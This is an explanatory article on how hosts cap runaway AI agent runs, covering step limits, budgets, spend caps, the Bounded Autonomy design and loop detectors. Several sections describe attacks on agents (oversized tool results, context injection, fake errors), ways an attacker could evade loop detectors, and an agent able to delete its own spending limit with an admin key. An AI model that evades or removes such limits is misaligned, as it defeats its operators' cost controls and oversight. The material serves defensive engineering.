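LangGraph, a framework made by the company LangChain, has a "recursion limit" that caps the number of super-steps in a run, not the depth of recursion, according to LangChain's *Graph API*. In each super-step, the framework runs every part of the workflow that is ready. For a simple agent, a model call takes one super-step, and all the tool calls in the model's reply together take one more. A run with *N* model calls therefore takes about 2*N* super-steps.

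This can confuse developers. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a forum user named nirgi asked how an agent with a limit of 50 had made 17 model calls and 60 tool calls. Another user worked out that the run had taken about 34 super-steps, because the tool calls ran in about 16 groups. The same limit would allow at most 25 model calls, or 16 if the developer added one processing stage before each call. Changing the agent can therefore reduce how many model calls it can make, even if the limit stays the same.

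LangGraph's Python version used to stop after 25 super-steps by default, according to source code quoted in *Best practices for parallel nodes (fanouts)*. The default was 10,000 in version 1.0.6 and has been 10,007 since version 1.1.4. The JavaScript version still stops at 25, according to LangChain's JavaScript guide. With the default settings, a simple agent can make 12 model calls in JavaScript and about 5,000 in Python. Even if compaction kept its context below 100,000 tokens, the agent could read up to 500 million tokens over 5,000 calls. The Python default therefore guarantees that the agent will stop, but does little to protect a user from a large bill.

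The old default interrupted legitimate work. According to LangChain's page on the error, complex workflows may reach the limit without any loop, and the page includes an example with the limit raised to 1,000. In *How to set recursion_limit for create_agent (v1)?*, UK59 asked for help with an agent that had stopped at the limit of 25, and another user suggested raising it to 50.

OpenAI's Agents SDK limits the number of steps, which it calls turns. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes a single loop that continues when one agent transfers the conversation to another, so the count continues too. The limit would therefore stop a billing agent and a support agent that keep transferring the same customer to each other. The default is 10 turns in the JavaScript version. In 2026, OpenAI added an option to remove the limit in both the JavaScript and Python versions.

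LangChain can also cap the number of model calls in one run or across all runs of a conversation (*ModelCallLimitMiddleware*). The conversation-wide limit is harder to get around because restarting the agent in the same conversation doesn't reset the count. Neither limit applies unless the developer sets a number.

| Software | What it counts | Default maximum | At the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
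| LangGraph, Python | Super-steps | 10,007 (formerly 25) | Error |
| LangGraph, JavaScript | Super-steps | 25 | Error |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Steps | 10 | Error, or an answer the developer has prepared |
| LangChain's model-call cap | Model calls | None | Closing message or error |
| Codex's shared budget | Tokens | None | Active agents finish their current response |

These were the defaults in late November 2026, when LangChain released LangGraph 1.2.24 and OpenAI released version 0.26.0 of the Agents SDK for Python.

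A low limit doesn't always take effect. LangChain's coding agent, Deep Agents Code, rejects any recursion limit below 25 and uses the next applicable setting or the default instead. A cautious user who asks for 10 may therefore get a looser limit than a user who asks for 25. A limit may also work on a developer's computer but not in the deployed program. In *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, rkauf set a limit of 100 that the agent obeyed locally, but the deployed version still stopped at 25, a safer limit than the one requested.

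A true recursion limit counts depth. Bubble, a platform for building web applications, applies one to ordinary workflows, which can schedule themselves or one another. According to Bubble's *Infinite recursion protection*, the platform counts how many times in a row this happens and terminates any workflow that exceeds the maximum. The count includes indirect recursion, such as workflow A scheduling B, which schedules A again. As with subagents, a depth limit doesn't restrict how many workflows can start at the same level.

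### What happens at the cap

When a run reaches its cap, the host may discard useful work. LangGraph raises an error instead of returning a result, so the program that started the agent gets nothing unless it has saved the intermediate steps. A user of OpenAI's kit reported the same problem in *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*. The agent had apparently completed some of its work, but the user couldn't retrieve it. When the user caught the error and tried one more round, the same error occurred.

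Developers can decide in advance what happens when a run reaches its limit. OpenAI's kit lets them supply a final answer for that case, such as a message asking the user to narrow the request. By default, LangChain's model-call cap ends the run with a message that the agent has exceeded its limit. A LangGraph program can also save its state after every super-step and resume from the last saved state with a higher limit.

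Resuming is safe if a person decides to do it. If the program resumes automatically after every error, it puts a capped run inside an uncapped loop, so the cap no longer limits the whole process.

Some caps don't end the run. In LangChain's JavaScript version, the cap on tool calls by default returns an error message for any further calls and lets the run continue until the model ends it. This protects the tool, but if the model keeps requesting it, each request still adds a paid model call. The host needs another limit to end such a run.

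### Timeouts, retries and circuit breakers

The host also has to limit time, in case a step never finishes. OpenAI added timeouts for function tools in version 0.9.0 of the Agents SDK. By default, when a tool times out, the host gives the model an error message instead of a result and the run continues, so the model may request the same call again. Developers can make the timeout raise an error in the program instead.

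When a call times out, the host stops waiting, but the work may continue. Suppose an agent requests a report that takes a database two minutes to produce, and the host waits only 30 seconds. The database keeps running the query unless the host sends a cancellation and the database acts on it. If the agent makes the request three times, three copies of the query may run at once. They slow one another down, which makes the next timeout more likely.

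A timeout on the whole run also covers the time between calls, and no step can reset it. But it limits spending only indirectly. At three seconds per model call, a run limited to one hour can make 1,200 calls, and subagents working in parallel can make many more.

Retry caps limit how many times the host repeats a failed operation. Temporal is software that lets long programs survive crashes. *LangGraph integration*, a part of its manual, gives an example that allows each part of a workflow at most three attempts of up to 30 seconds each. Each part can then take up to 90 seconds, plus any waiting time between attempts.

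The number of attempts doesn't show what those attempts did. If a bank makes a payment that an agent ordered but replies after the timeout, the host can't tell whether the payment went through. A retry may charge the customer again, so a cap of three attempts still allows three charges.

The usual protection against duplicate payments is an idempotency key, a unique label that the host attaches to every attempt at the same payment so that the bank can recognize a repeat. This works when the host itself retries. It may fail if the host reports a timeout to the model and the model requests the payment again, because the host may treat that request as a new payment and give it a new key.

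A circuit breaker counts a service's recent failures across all calls. After five failures in a row, for example, it blocks all calls to that service for 30 seconds and then lets one trial call through. If the trial succeeds, the breaker allows calls again. Otherwise, it blocks them for another 30 seconds. This is useful when hundreds of agents depend on one overloaded service, since their retries would keep it overloaded.

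Circuit breakers are a weak defense against endless runs. An agent that keeps rephrasing a search gets a valid reply every time, so the breaker has no failures to count. The two booking tools that send an agent back and forth do return errors, but many breakers count only timeouts and server faults, not requests that a working service refuses. Even a breaker that trips blocks calls only temporarily. With a 30-second wait, it could let through 2,880 trial calls a day. It effectively limits failed calls only if it keeps blocking them until a person resets it.

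### How nested limits multiply

Limits that are reasonable individually can multiply into a very large total. The coding assistant that Lee and colleagues tested could take up to 1,000 steps with up to 20 tool calls in each, for a total of 20,000 calls. If the host may attempt each call three times, the maximum rises to 60,000 attempts. With a 30-second timeout on each attempt, making them one after another could take almost 21 days. If every attempt also allowed 10 rounds of questions from an MCP server, as the MCP project's Python kit does by default, the server could receive 600,000 requests.

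A single count, deadline or budget for the whole run avoids this multiplication.

### Budgets and when the host checks them

A budget is measured in what the user pays for, so there is no need to convert steps to money. Its weakness is usually that it is checked too late. The exact number of tokens a model call used is available only after the call ends, so a host that only adds up past usage may not block further calls until one has already exceeded the budget.

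The overrun can be large because late calls use the most tokens. Suppose a run has used 495,000 tokens of a 500,000-token budget. Because 5,000 remain, the host allows another call. If the context has grown to 150,000 tokens and the model writes 16,000 more, the run ends at 661,000, almost a third over budget. Strands Agents, an open-source kit for building agents, describes its limit on total tokens as a "soft cap".

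To prevent the overrun, the host has to check before the call. It can count the tokens in the request, add the maximum length of the reply and refuse the call if the sum exceeds the number of tokens left. In this example, it would compare 166,000 with 5,000 and stop the run.

### Spending caps at the provider

A model provider's servers can also enforce a limit. This protects the user even if the host has a bug or an agent starts a new session that the host doesn't count. The provider has to refuse requests once the limit is reached, but many controls that look like caps only send a warning.

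According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, a spend alert notifies the customer when monthly spending reaches a set amount but doesn't block requests. A hard spend limit makes further requests fail with an error until the customer raises or removes the limit or the next month begins. Customers can set hard limits for a whole organization or one project and, according to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors*, for a single API key, the password-like code that a program uses to send requests.

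OpenAI introduced hard limits for organizations and projects on July 22, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). Earlier settings with similar names did less than some customers expected. In *Project limits not being respected*, a customer said OpenAI's support staff had confirmed that project limits only sent notifications, contrary to the documentation at the time. A reply in *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project* quotes a description of the monthly budget, which says that requests beyond it would "continue to be processed without interruption". A customer who relied on such a budget to stop a runaway agent would have received an email, but the charges would have continued.

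OpenAI warns that spending can slightly exceed even a hard limit because enforcement takes time. A limit on a project also stops every program in it, so if an agent uses up a month's allowance on the second day, the company's customer chat may fail too. Giving agents their own project or key confines the failure to them.

The host also has to handle the refusal correctly. OpenAI uses the same error code, 429, for reaching a spending limit and for sending too many requests in a short time. Waiting and retrying makes sense after too many requests, but OpenAI says it doesn't restore access after a spending error. A host that retries every 429 error would therefore enter another loop, though this one costs much less.

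The agent must also be unable to change the limit. OpenAI's *Spend Limit* documents a single command that lets anyone with an administrator's key delete an organization's hard limit. An agent that can run shell commands and read that key could therefore remove the limit. A limit at one provider also doesn't cover other providers' models or paid services that the agent uses through its tools.

### Bounded Autonomy

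*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the most complete design of this kind, which combines limits on subtasks, tokens, time and retries. It is meant for companies whose agents handle routine business, such as changing a booking or refunding an order. The design assumes an attacker who can alter anything the agent reads through its tools but can't alter the host.

Before a run, the host loads a fixed graph of subtasks. A refund, for example, might require the agent to identify the customer, check the order and then send the money. Each subtask has a list of permitted tools and a test for completion. The agent can plan freely within a subtask, but it can't add subtasks or change their order. The graph has no cycles, so the number of unfinished subtasks can only fall.

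The host, not the agent, decides when a subtask is complete. It checks the company's own records, such as the status of the order, against a test that the agent never sees. The check uses no model, and the word "completed" in a tool's reply has no effect on it. If the records pass, the host issues a certificate that unlocks the next subtask. It then replaces the conversation with a short list of facts and remaining duties, so the agent doesn't have to reread earlier messages in later subtasks.

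Each subtask receives one token budget, and retrying, restarting or renaming the subtask doesn't add to it. To set the amount, Chen and colleagues recorded normal runs and calculated the budget each subtask had needed. This is larger than the number of tokens the subtask used, because before each call the host reserves the most tokens the call could use. For example, if a subtask makes two calls that each reserve 36,000 tokens and use 22,000, it uses 44,000 in total but needs a budget of 58,000 to cover the 22,000 used by the first call and the 36,000 reserved for the second.

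Chen and colleagues base the budget on the most demanding subtask in each example task. They take the 95th percentile of these figures, adjust it for how far off the estimate was on held-out examples, and add 2%. All subtasks for the same type of business therefore get about the same budget, sized for the hardest ones.

Every model call passes through a gateway, the part of the host that holds the keys to the models and tools. The gateway reserves the maximum cost, makes the call, records the actual cost and returns the difference. It releases the result to the agent only after checking it. At every moment, the accounts satisfy

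*H* = *S* + *P* + *A*<sub>node</sub> + *A*<sub>ordinary</sub> + *A*<sub>recovery</sub>

where *H* is the budget for the whole run, *S* is what the run has spent, and *P* is what the gateway has reserved for calls in progress. The other three terms are unspent credit: *A*<sub>node</sub> belongs to subtasks that have received their budgets, *A*<sub>ordinary</sub> is not yet assigned, and *A*<sub>recovery</sub> is for repairing interrupted subtasks.

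The table shows a run with a budget of one million tokens, a tenth of it set aside for recovery. The first subtask receives 200,000 tokens. Its first request contains 20,000 tokens and allows a reply of up to 16,000, so the gateway reserves 36,000. The model writes only 2,000, so the request actually uses 22,000.

| Event | *S* | *P* | *A*<sub>node</sub> | *A*<sub>ordinary</sub> | *A*<sub>recovery</sub> |
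|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run starts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Subtask receives its budget | 0 | 0 | 200,000 | 700,000 | 100,000 |
| Gateway reserves the call | 0 | 36,000 | 164,000 | 700,000 | 100,000 |
| Gateway records the cost | 22,000 | 0 | 178,000 | 700,000 | 100,000 |

Each row adds up to one million. No account can fall below zero, so *S* can never exceed *H*. The unspent amount, *H* − *S*, is a loop variant because every model call lowers it and nothing raises it. The proof depends on the provider enforcing the maximum reply length. If a call uses more than the gateway reserved, the gateway ends the run, but the guarantee has already failed for it.

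Tool calls may use no tokens, so a token budget alone wouldn't stop a loop that made no model calls. Chen and colleagues therefore also limited each run in their experiments to 100 steps, 100 model calls, 400 tool calls and 35 minutes, and each tool call to two minutes.

### Recovery without a new budget

A hard limit can turn a small problem into a failed task. But if the host gives an interrupted subtask more tokens, an attacker can cause interruptions to obtain them. Chen and colleagues address this with a recovery pool that all subtasks share and that is never refilled. It holds 10% of the run's budget, and the host may use it for at most three recovery attempts per run.

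Recovery can begin when a subtask runs out of budget, when the host detects repetition without progress, or after a temporary fault such as a timeout. The host first establishes what has already happened outside the program. It may repeat an action that it knows never took place, and it keeps the result of one that succeeded. If it can't find out whether an action took place, it must not simply try again. This rule would prevent the repeated payment, but it would sometimes leave a task unfinished.

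The host then builds a new context from verified facts and leaves out suspect material. This probably matters as much as the extra tokens, because an agent that restarted with the attacker's text in its context might fail the same way.

### How well it worked

Chen and colleagues tested the design on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop, a telephone company and a bank, plus a few very simple tasks. They used 127 tasks for the final tests and others to set the budgets. The comparison agent had the same graph of subtasks, step cap and deadline, but no certificates, token budgets, gateway or recovery. The experiment therefore measures what the full design adds to ordinary coarse limits.

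The design made little difference on normal tasks. With Qwen3.8-Flash, the agent completed 76% of tasks with or without the design, and average use was 179,800 tokens with it and 179,400 without. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the design raised success from 83% to 86% and cut token use by 1.4%. Results for individual businesses varied more, but the airline and the bank had only 20 test tasks each, so a difference of two tasks changes their success rates by 10 percentage points.

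The attacks inserted oversized text into one tool result, added a long message to the context after up to four tool calls, or replaced up to four tool calls with false timeout errors. The table gives the results with Qwen at the highest intensity of each attack.

| Attack | Tokens, comparison agent | Tokens, Bounded Autonomy | Reduction | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversized tool result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 76.9% | −3 points |
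| Repeated context injection | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | −14 points |
| Induced errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | +5 points |

The design worked best against oversized tool results. As the inserted text grew from 64 to 512 kilobytes, the comparison agent's token use more than tripled, while use under Bounded Autonomy stayed between 201,400 and 219,300 tokens. The comparison agent never exceeded its 100-step cap, which confirms that a step cap does little to limit the size of each step.

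The protected agent completed 43% of tasks under the most intense repeated context injection, compared with 57% for the comparison agent. At the three lower intensities, the protected agent did about as well or slightly better. Some of the savings under the heaviest attack therefore came from stopping runs that would have succeeded if the host had let them continue.

The design achieved its smallest reduction against loops, where a hard limit is most desirable. It removed 29% of the extra tokens caused by the loop attack (11,100 of 38,900), compared with about 65% for repeated context injection and 96% for oversized results. However, the loop attack was mild. The tools worked normally again after at most four false errors, and the 38,900 extra tokens increased the comparison agent's use by only 22%.

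The saving may also be small because a budget sized for the hardest subtask easily leaves room for a few retries. The five-point gain in success is about six tasks and could be chance. With DeepSeek, the protected agent used about 8% fewer tokens than the comparison agent under the strongest error attack, but completed fewer tasks.

This experiment doesn't show how the design would handle a tool that fails forever. The accounting implies that the run would end once it used up its budget or reached another limit. A plain step cap would also end it, and the difference in cost between the two hasn't been measured.

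Chen and colleagues repeated the attacks with recovery turned off, averaged the results over all intensities, and found that the recovery pool was essential.

| Attack | Subtasks repaired | Share of recovery pool used | Tasks completed with recovery | Tasks completed without recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated context injection | 77% | 39% | 58% | 21% |
| Oversized tool result | 81% | 19% | 64% | 23% |
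| Induced errors | 59% | 32% | 55% | 31% |

The share repaired is the percentage of subtasks admitted to recovery by the host that were then repaired. Without recovery, the protected agent completed fewer than a third of tasks under any attack. Budgets alone would have controlled the cost but let an attacker stop most of the work, which may be all the attacker wants. Induced errors were the hardest to recover from, because the host gave up on subtasks that kept failing or made no progress.

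### Work that software cannot check

Bounded Autonomy works only for tasks that can be divided into subtasks beforehand, with records that prove when each subtask is complete. A refund meets these conditions, but an open-ended task such as a literature search does not. For an open-ended task, the host would have to rely on a model's opinion to issue certificates, which the design is meant to avoid.

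Setting the budgets also takes preparation. Chen and colleagues fitted a separate estimate for each combination of model and business, so changing the model means collecting new examples. Their formula needs at least 19 example tasks. It treats a failed task as needing unlimited credit, so it cannot produce a budget if more than about 5% of the examples are failures. With either model, the agents completed only about half of the bank's test tasks, so it is unclear how the formula produced a budget for the bank.

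Even without certificates, a host can reserve tokens before each call, keep one budget that nothing refills and set a deadline for any task, including an open-ended one. These parts of the design guarantee that the run ends. But if such a run exhausts its budget, the host can't tell whether the agent was stuck, nearly finished or making steady progress on a task that needed a larger budget.

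## Detecting a loop while it runs

A step cap or a budget has to be large enough for the longest legitimate run, and a stuck agent can use all of it. A loop detector, which is code that watches a run for repetition or lack of progress and intervenes, can stop a stuck agent much earlier. With the two booking tools that send an agent back and forth, a run that reaches a 50-step cap reads 862,500 input tokens. Stopping it after six rounds, or 12 steps, would cut that to 93,000. The host could then ask the user about the contradiction while there is still money to act on the answer.

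Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *TokenEconomizer* why a single cap on steps is a poor substitute for loop detection. They examined 60 coding tasks from six software projects. The 10 failed runs were 17% of the total but accounted for 32% of the spending. In one project, failed runs averaged 45 steps and successful ones 20, so a cap between the two would have saved money. In another, failed runs averaged 36 steps and successful ones 31, so any cap low enough to shorten the failures would have cut off many successes.

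A detector can also catch runs that merely make no progress. Source code analysis before release, such as that of Hou and colleagues, leaves out these runs.

### When repetition proves that a run is endless

If a deterministic process returns to exactly the same complete state, it is in an infinite loop. For example, if the state is the same at steps 3 and 7, it is also the same at steps 4 and 8, at steps 5 and 9, and so on, so the process repeats the same four states forever. A detector would need no threshold for this kind of repetition, because a single exact match proves the loop.

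The complete state includes everything that can affect the next step: the context, the random-number generator, the host's variables, and any files, websites or clocks that the agent reads. It also includes the step counter, so a run with a step cap never returns to the same complete state.

Even when an agent has no counter, its growing context, partly random output and changing surroundings usually prevent an exact match. The Bisheng wrapper comes closest because it can send the model exactly the same text twice.

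An agent can be stuck in a loop even if its state never repeats exactly. In *Gemini 2.5-flash stuck in a tool call loop*, a developer reports that the model sometimes called one tool endlessly with the same parameters, at temperature zero and with a fixed random seed. Each reply presumably made the context longer, so the state never repeated, but the extra text didn't change the model's choice. Compaction can also return an agent to nearly the same context as before, and the agent may then redo the same work until the context fills again.

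Detectors therefore rely on approximate signs, and each sign needs a threshold.

### Signs of a loop

The simplest sign of a loop is a repeated tool call with identical arguments. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that converts each call's tool name and arguments into a short code, called a hash, and keeps the last 20 hashes. It detects a loop within three repetitions. The developers added this check after agents kept trying to read files that didn't exist. The coding agent Crush, according to its source file *loop_detection.go*, checks the last 10 steps and reports a loop if the same call appears more than five times. It can't report a loop before step 10.

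Comparing results as well as calls avoids some false alarms. *DeLoop* (2026) defines a loop as a repeated call with identical arguments and an identical result. In its example, an agent has to count groups of servers on a grid. It searches for an unvisited server three times without marking the one it has found, so it gets the same coordinates each time. A detector of this kind takes only a few lines:

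```
recent = empty list
after each tool call:
    key = hash(tool name, arguments, result)
    add key to recent, keeping only the last 10
    if key appears 3 times in recent:
        report a loop
```

An agent may also loop by alternating between actions. *CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) looks for repeating patterns of two to four actions in agents that operate a desktop, and treats clicks on nearby points of the screen as the same action.

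To detect repeated errors, Li and colleagues remove numbers, memory addresses and file paths from the first error line of each failed result, then compare the lines. This would match the booking tools' messages even if each had a new reference number.

Repetition detectors look for a phrase or block of text that recurs within a model's reply. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* compared two of them with human judgements of 81 replies. One raised 5 false alarms and missed 8 loops, and the other, Antidoom, raised 1 false alarm and missed 18. The missed loops were mostly long blocks or lists that changed slightly each time. The researchers selected the replies partly by what their detector had reported, so these are not typical error rates.

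A detector can catch reworded repetition by comparing meanings. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. This might give an earlier warning, since Duan and colleagues found in their examples that models repeat ideas well before they repeat exact words. *The Mirror Loop* (2025) proposes reporting a loop when three successive outputs are nearly the same by this measure. The paper predicts that more than 85% of the alarms would be correct, but this prediction was untested.

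Other detectors check the task's progress instead of the agent's actions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests checking whether the agent's files are unchanged after several steps, or whether its edits are shrinking toward zero. For research questions, *AgentLoop* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has a model check which parts of the user's request the collected evidence supports. If evidence is missing, the agent may call another tool. If the evidence is there but the answer is incomplete, the agent must write the answer from that evidence.

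A second model can also read the recent steps and judge whether the agent is stuck. This is the most flexible method because it doesn't require steps to match exactly and can consider the purpose of the task.

### One run, three detectors

In the following invented run, an agent waits for an installation to finish and then tries to fix two failing tests, A and B. Each edit that fixes one test breaks the other, and no two edits are identical. The "same call" detector fires when a call appears three times in the last 10 steps. The "same result" detector is the one in the pseudocode. The "no progress" detector starts with the first test run and fires when four steps pass without a new low in the number of failing tests.

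| Step | Action | Result | Same call | Same result | No progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check installation | 40% done | | | |
| 2 | Check installation | 80% done | | | |
| 3 | Check installation | Finished | Fires | | |
| 4 | Run tests | A and B fail | | | |
| 5 | Edit code to fix A | Saved | | | |
| 6 | Run tests | B fails | | | |
| 7 | Edit code to fix B | Saved | | | |
| 8 | Run tests | A fails | Fires | | |
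| 9 | Edit code to fix A | Saved | | | |
| 10 | Run tests | B fails | Fires | | Fires |

The "same call" detector raises a false alarm at step 3, when the installation is going well. Its later alarms occur during a real loop, but they are triggered only by the agent running the tests after every edit, as it should. The detector would have raised these alarms at the same steps even if each edit had fixed another test.

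The "same result" detector raises no false alarm, but it misses the loop. If the agent continued in the same way, the detector would fire at step 14, the third time that only B fails. This assumes that the test output is identical each time, but many test programs print how long they took, and a difference of a hundredth of a second would make otherwise identical results differ.

The "no progress" detector correctly fires at step 10, but it works only because this task has a number that measures progress. It would also fire, wrongly, if the agent spent four steps reading code to understand a difficult bug.

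### Thresholds in current software

Several products include loop detectors, among them the open-source coding agent OpenHands and Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line. OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models, describes the detector in its agent-building kit in *Doom-Loop Detection*. *Tool-loop detection* lists the thresholds for the personal assistant OpenClaw.

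| Software | Default threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 4 identical actions with identical results, 3 with errors, 3 messages in a row without user input, or 6 rounds of alternation | Can stop the run |
| Gemini CLI | 5 identical calls in a row | Sends the model a message, then stops the run if it happens again |
| OpenClaw | 10 repetitions, then 20 | Warns, then blocks |
| OpenClaw, after compaction | 3 identical calls with identical results | Stops the run |
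| OpenRouter | 2 identical calls, then 3, then 6 | Records, then refuses the call, then stops the run |

The figures for Gemini CLI come from comments in koda-core's *loop_guard.rs*, part of another coding agent that copied Gemini CLI's method. According to the same comments, Claude Code and Codex have no loop detection because they "trust the model". This description is undated and comes from an outsider, and either product may have changed since.

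Gemini CLI's rule would never fire on the booking tools, because the agent alternates between them and never makes the same call twice in a row. OpenRouter doesn't reset a tool's count when the agent uses another tool in between, so it would reject both calls early. OpenHands would detect the alternation after six rounds if the error messages stayed the same.

OpenHands turns its detector on by default, but OpenRouter and OpenClaw leave theirs off. OpenClaw recommends its main detector for smaller models and says the most capable ones rarely need it. It also has a separate check that runs after compaction unless the user explicitly turns detection off. A user who copies the documented default, "false", into the settings file therefore disables that check.

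### How accurate the detectors are

The most direct measurement is in *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications* by George, Ray and colleagues (2025). They recorded 1,575 runs of an agent they had built to answer questions about the stock market. They labelled 57 runs as bad cycles because the run hit LangGraph's limit or the agent kept regenerating information it already had. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of bad cycles the detector finds.

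| What the detector looks for | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Unusually frequent links between operations | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Unusually frequent sequences of operations | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| Outputs with similar meanings | 0.16 | 0.91 |
| Frequent sequences, then similar outputs | 0.62 | 0.86 |

The detector that combined checking sequences of operations with comparing meanings found about 49 of the 57 bad cycles and raised about 30 false alarms. Checking sequences alone raised too many false alarms because healthy runs also repeat operations. Comparing meanings alone raised 267, mainly because an embedding model produces similar embeddings for tables of share prices from two different companies.

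The combined detector labelled 98% of runs correctly, but a detector that never fired would have scored 96% because bad cycles were rare. George and colleagues chose the thresholds that worked best on the same runs they used for scoring, so the detectors would probably do worse on new runs. The detectors analyzed complete recordings, including runs that a limit had already ended. The study therefore doesn't measure how early an alarm would come, and catching a loop early is the main advantage of detection over a cap.

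Repetition is an even weaker sign when the agent is capable. In the 60 coding runs that Li and colleagues examined, 36 of the 50 successful runs repeated an earlier error, as did 9 of the 10 failed runs. An alarm at the first repeated error would therefore have gone off in 45 runs, only 9 of which failed.

A stricter sign of a loop predicts failure better. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counted a step as repeated only if the agent had already taken the same action in the same state at least twice. In simulated tasks, this happened in 44 of 134 household runs (68% of which failed), 64 of 100 map-reading runs (95%) and 51 of 100 cooking runs (86%). Weaker agents or harder tasks may explain some of the difference from the coding runs.

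*CURA* (2026) tested a rule that flags a computer-operating agent as looping if the same three actions recur at least three times over more than 40 steps and few recent actions are new. The rule agreed with a manual review on 12 of 15 long runs. It wrongly flagged an agent that was formatting table cells one at a time and missed agents that kept switching between wrong approaches. *CURA* concludes that a practical detector needs a measure of progress, such as a change in a file. In the same tests, only 4 of 71 failures were action loops that reached the step cap, so even a perfect detector of such loops would have prevented few failures.

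### Warning, redirecting and stopping

There are about 30 false alarms for every 49 correct ones, so stopping the run at every alarm would discard a good deal of useful work. Most products therefore start with a milder response. Bounded Autonomy, described by Chen and colleagues, similarly suspends a subtask when it detects an anomaly and allows a limited attempt at recovery.

The mildest response is a message telling the model that it is repeating itself. How well this works seems to depend on what the model has to do next. *RADAgent* (2026) describes an agent for processing genetic data that tended to repeat a tool call when it should have finished. A message asking for a summary ended the loop in 12 of 14 cases. Lee and Choi gave a similar warning to a small open model operating a desktop, and the model repeated exactly the same action in 61.5% of cases. Summarizing finished work is probably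 much easier for a model than finding another way to do something that has failed.

Lee and Choi therefore had the host force a change. When their detector finds a loop, it prompts the model for four possible next actions, discards those that match the loop and lets the model choose from the rest. In nearly half of these cases, all four suggestions were different. The full method, which also double-checks whether the task is finished, raised success on 361 desktop tasks from 35.3% to 38.8%, compared with 37.0% for the warning alone.

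A loop detector that triggers after too few repetitions can lose most of its benefit. For a smaller model that used only the loop-breaking part, the success rate rose from 32.8% to 34.8% when the detector required three repetitions, but only to 33.0% when it required two. Lee and Choi suggest that the lower threshold interrupted legitimate repetition.

Li and colleagues tested a staged way of handling coding agents that get stuck. A simple rule looks for repeated errors or an unusually long run, and a model then judges whether the agent is stuck. If the model decides it is, the agent receives advice to try something different. The host stops the run if the pattern returns and the model again finds the agent stuck. The host can also stop a very long run without consulting the model if several signs of failure occur together.

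In one run, the agent had edited the same file 11 times without running a test. After the advice, it ran the tests, which passed, and finished in 31 steps, compared with 42 in a run without the controller.

The average effect was much smaller. Used alone, this method cut costs by 7.1% with Claude Sonnet 5 and 5.4% with Claude Opus 4.8, after counting the cost of the judge. The success rate rose from 74.7% to 76.2% with Sonnet and fell from 74.0% to 72.6% with Opus. Failed runs had accounted for 32% of spending in the earlier sample, so breaking loops could not easily recover most of that money.

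Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, reports a larger gain, from 43 to 72 solved tasks out of 169, for a package that included reminders about repeated or stalled work. But the package also shortened old tool results, which matters more when the model has a very small context, as it did here. With a much larger context, the package made little difference on the same tasks, which suggests that the reminders were not the main cause of the gain.

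Another response is to switch to a stronger model. OpenRouter can do this for one step and then switch back, with a cap on how often it happens. As with LangChain's cap on tool calls, the model can keep looping after any response that doesn't stop the run, so the host still needs a hard limit.

### Legitimate repetition and hidden loops

The most common complaint about loop detectors is that they interrupt agents that are only waiting. An agent that checks a slow job every minute may get the reply "still running" ten times. Comparing results can't distinguish this from a loop, because the results are identical. *DeLoop* treats such a call as adding no new information, even though each reply tells the agent that the job was still running a minute after the last check.

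The usual solution is to exempt particular tools. OpenRouter lets developers exclude a status check from counting, and its handlers can also weaken the response for a single tool. An exempt tool can loop unnoticed if the job never finishes, so it needs its own time limit. It is often better to replace the status check with a tool that waits until the job finishes or times out, because this removes the repetition.

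A detector can also miss repetition when something small changes. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), a single call with different arguments ends a streak of identical ones, so an agent that added a space to its search on every fifth attempt would never trigger the reminder. OpenHands compares the model's stated reasoning as well as the action, so it may miss a repeated action if the reasoning is reworded. Ordinary tool calls between the repeated ones can also hide a cycle, as Lee and colleagues suspected in their experiments with malicious tools.

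Developers can tell the detector which differences to ignore. OpenRouter's example treats searches for "Cats" and " cats " as the same, and OpenClaw ignores the duration and process number of a shell command. But ignoring too much causes false alarms. If a detector ignored file paths in tool calls, an agent that added the same header to 30 files would appear to be repeating one edit.

These adjustments handle accidental variation but don't stop an attacker who knows the detector's rules. Someone who controls a tool's replies can make each one different, which defeats any detector that requires identical results. A detector that checks for similar meanings or a lack of progress is harder to evade, but none of these studies tested one against an attacker trying to evade it.

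### The cost of warnings and judges

A warning adds text to a context that may already be too long, but it adds little if the host sends it only once. A 100-token warning after step 10 of a 50-step run adds 4,000 input tokens in total, because the model processes it again in each of the 40 remaining steps. Repeating the warning after every subsequent step would bring the total to 82,000. The agent in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* therefore receives at most one reminder for each streak of five identical calls.

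A judging model takes more compute, since each judgement is another model call. Li and colleagues limit these calls by running the judge only after the simple rule has fired, and at most once every five steps. The judge receives a short list of recent actions and errors instead of the full context. On average, it ran about once for every four tasks, and the host redirected roughly one run in ten.

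However, a judging model can make mistakes when it is given too little context. Gemini CLI's judge wrongly reported loops when agents made similar changes to many files. *fix(core): reduce LLM-based loop detection false positives* (SandyTao520, 2026) attributes this partly to the judge receiving only the recent steps and not the user's request, so it could not distinguish requested repetition from a loop. The developers added the request to the judge's input and instructed it to compare file names and other arguments. They also moved the first check from step 30 to step 40 and increased the usual interval between checks from 3 steps to 10.

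Checking later reduces false alarms but loses some of the advantage over a cap. A loop that begins at step 5 and involves no identical calls can now run for 35 steps before the judge first checks it. An automated reviewer of the change pointed out that giving the judge the user's request also gives it more text that could contain misleading instructions. The developers responded by marking where the request begins and ends, which may help but doesn't guarantee that the judge will ignore instructions inside it.

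## Whether strict limits harm useful long runs

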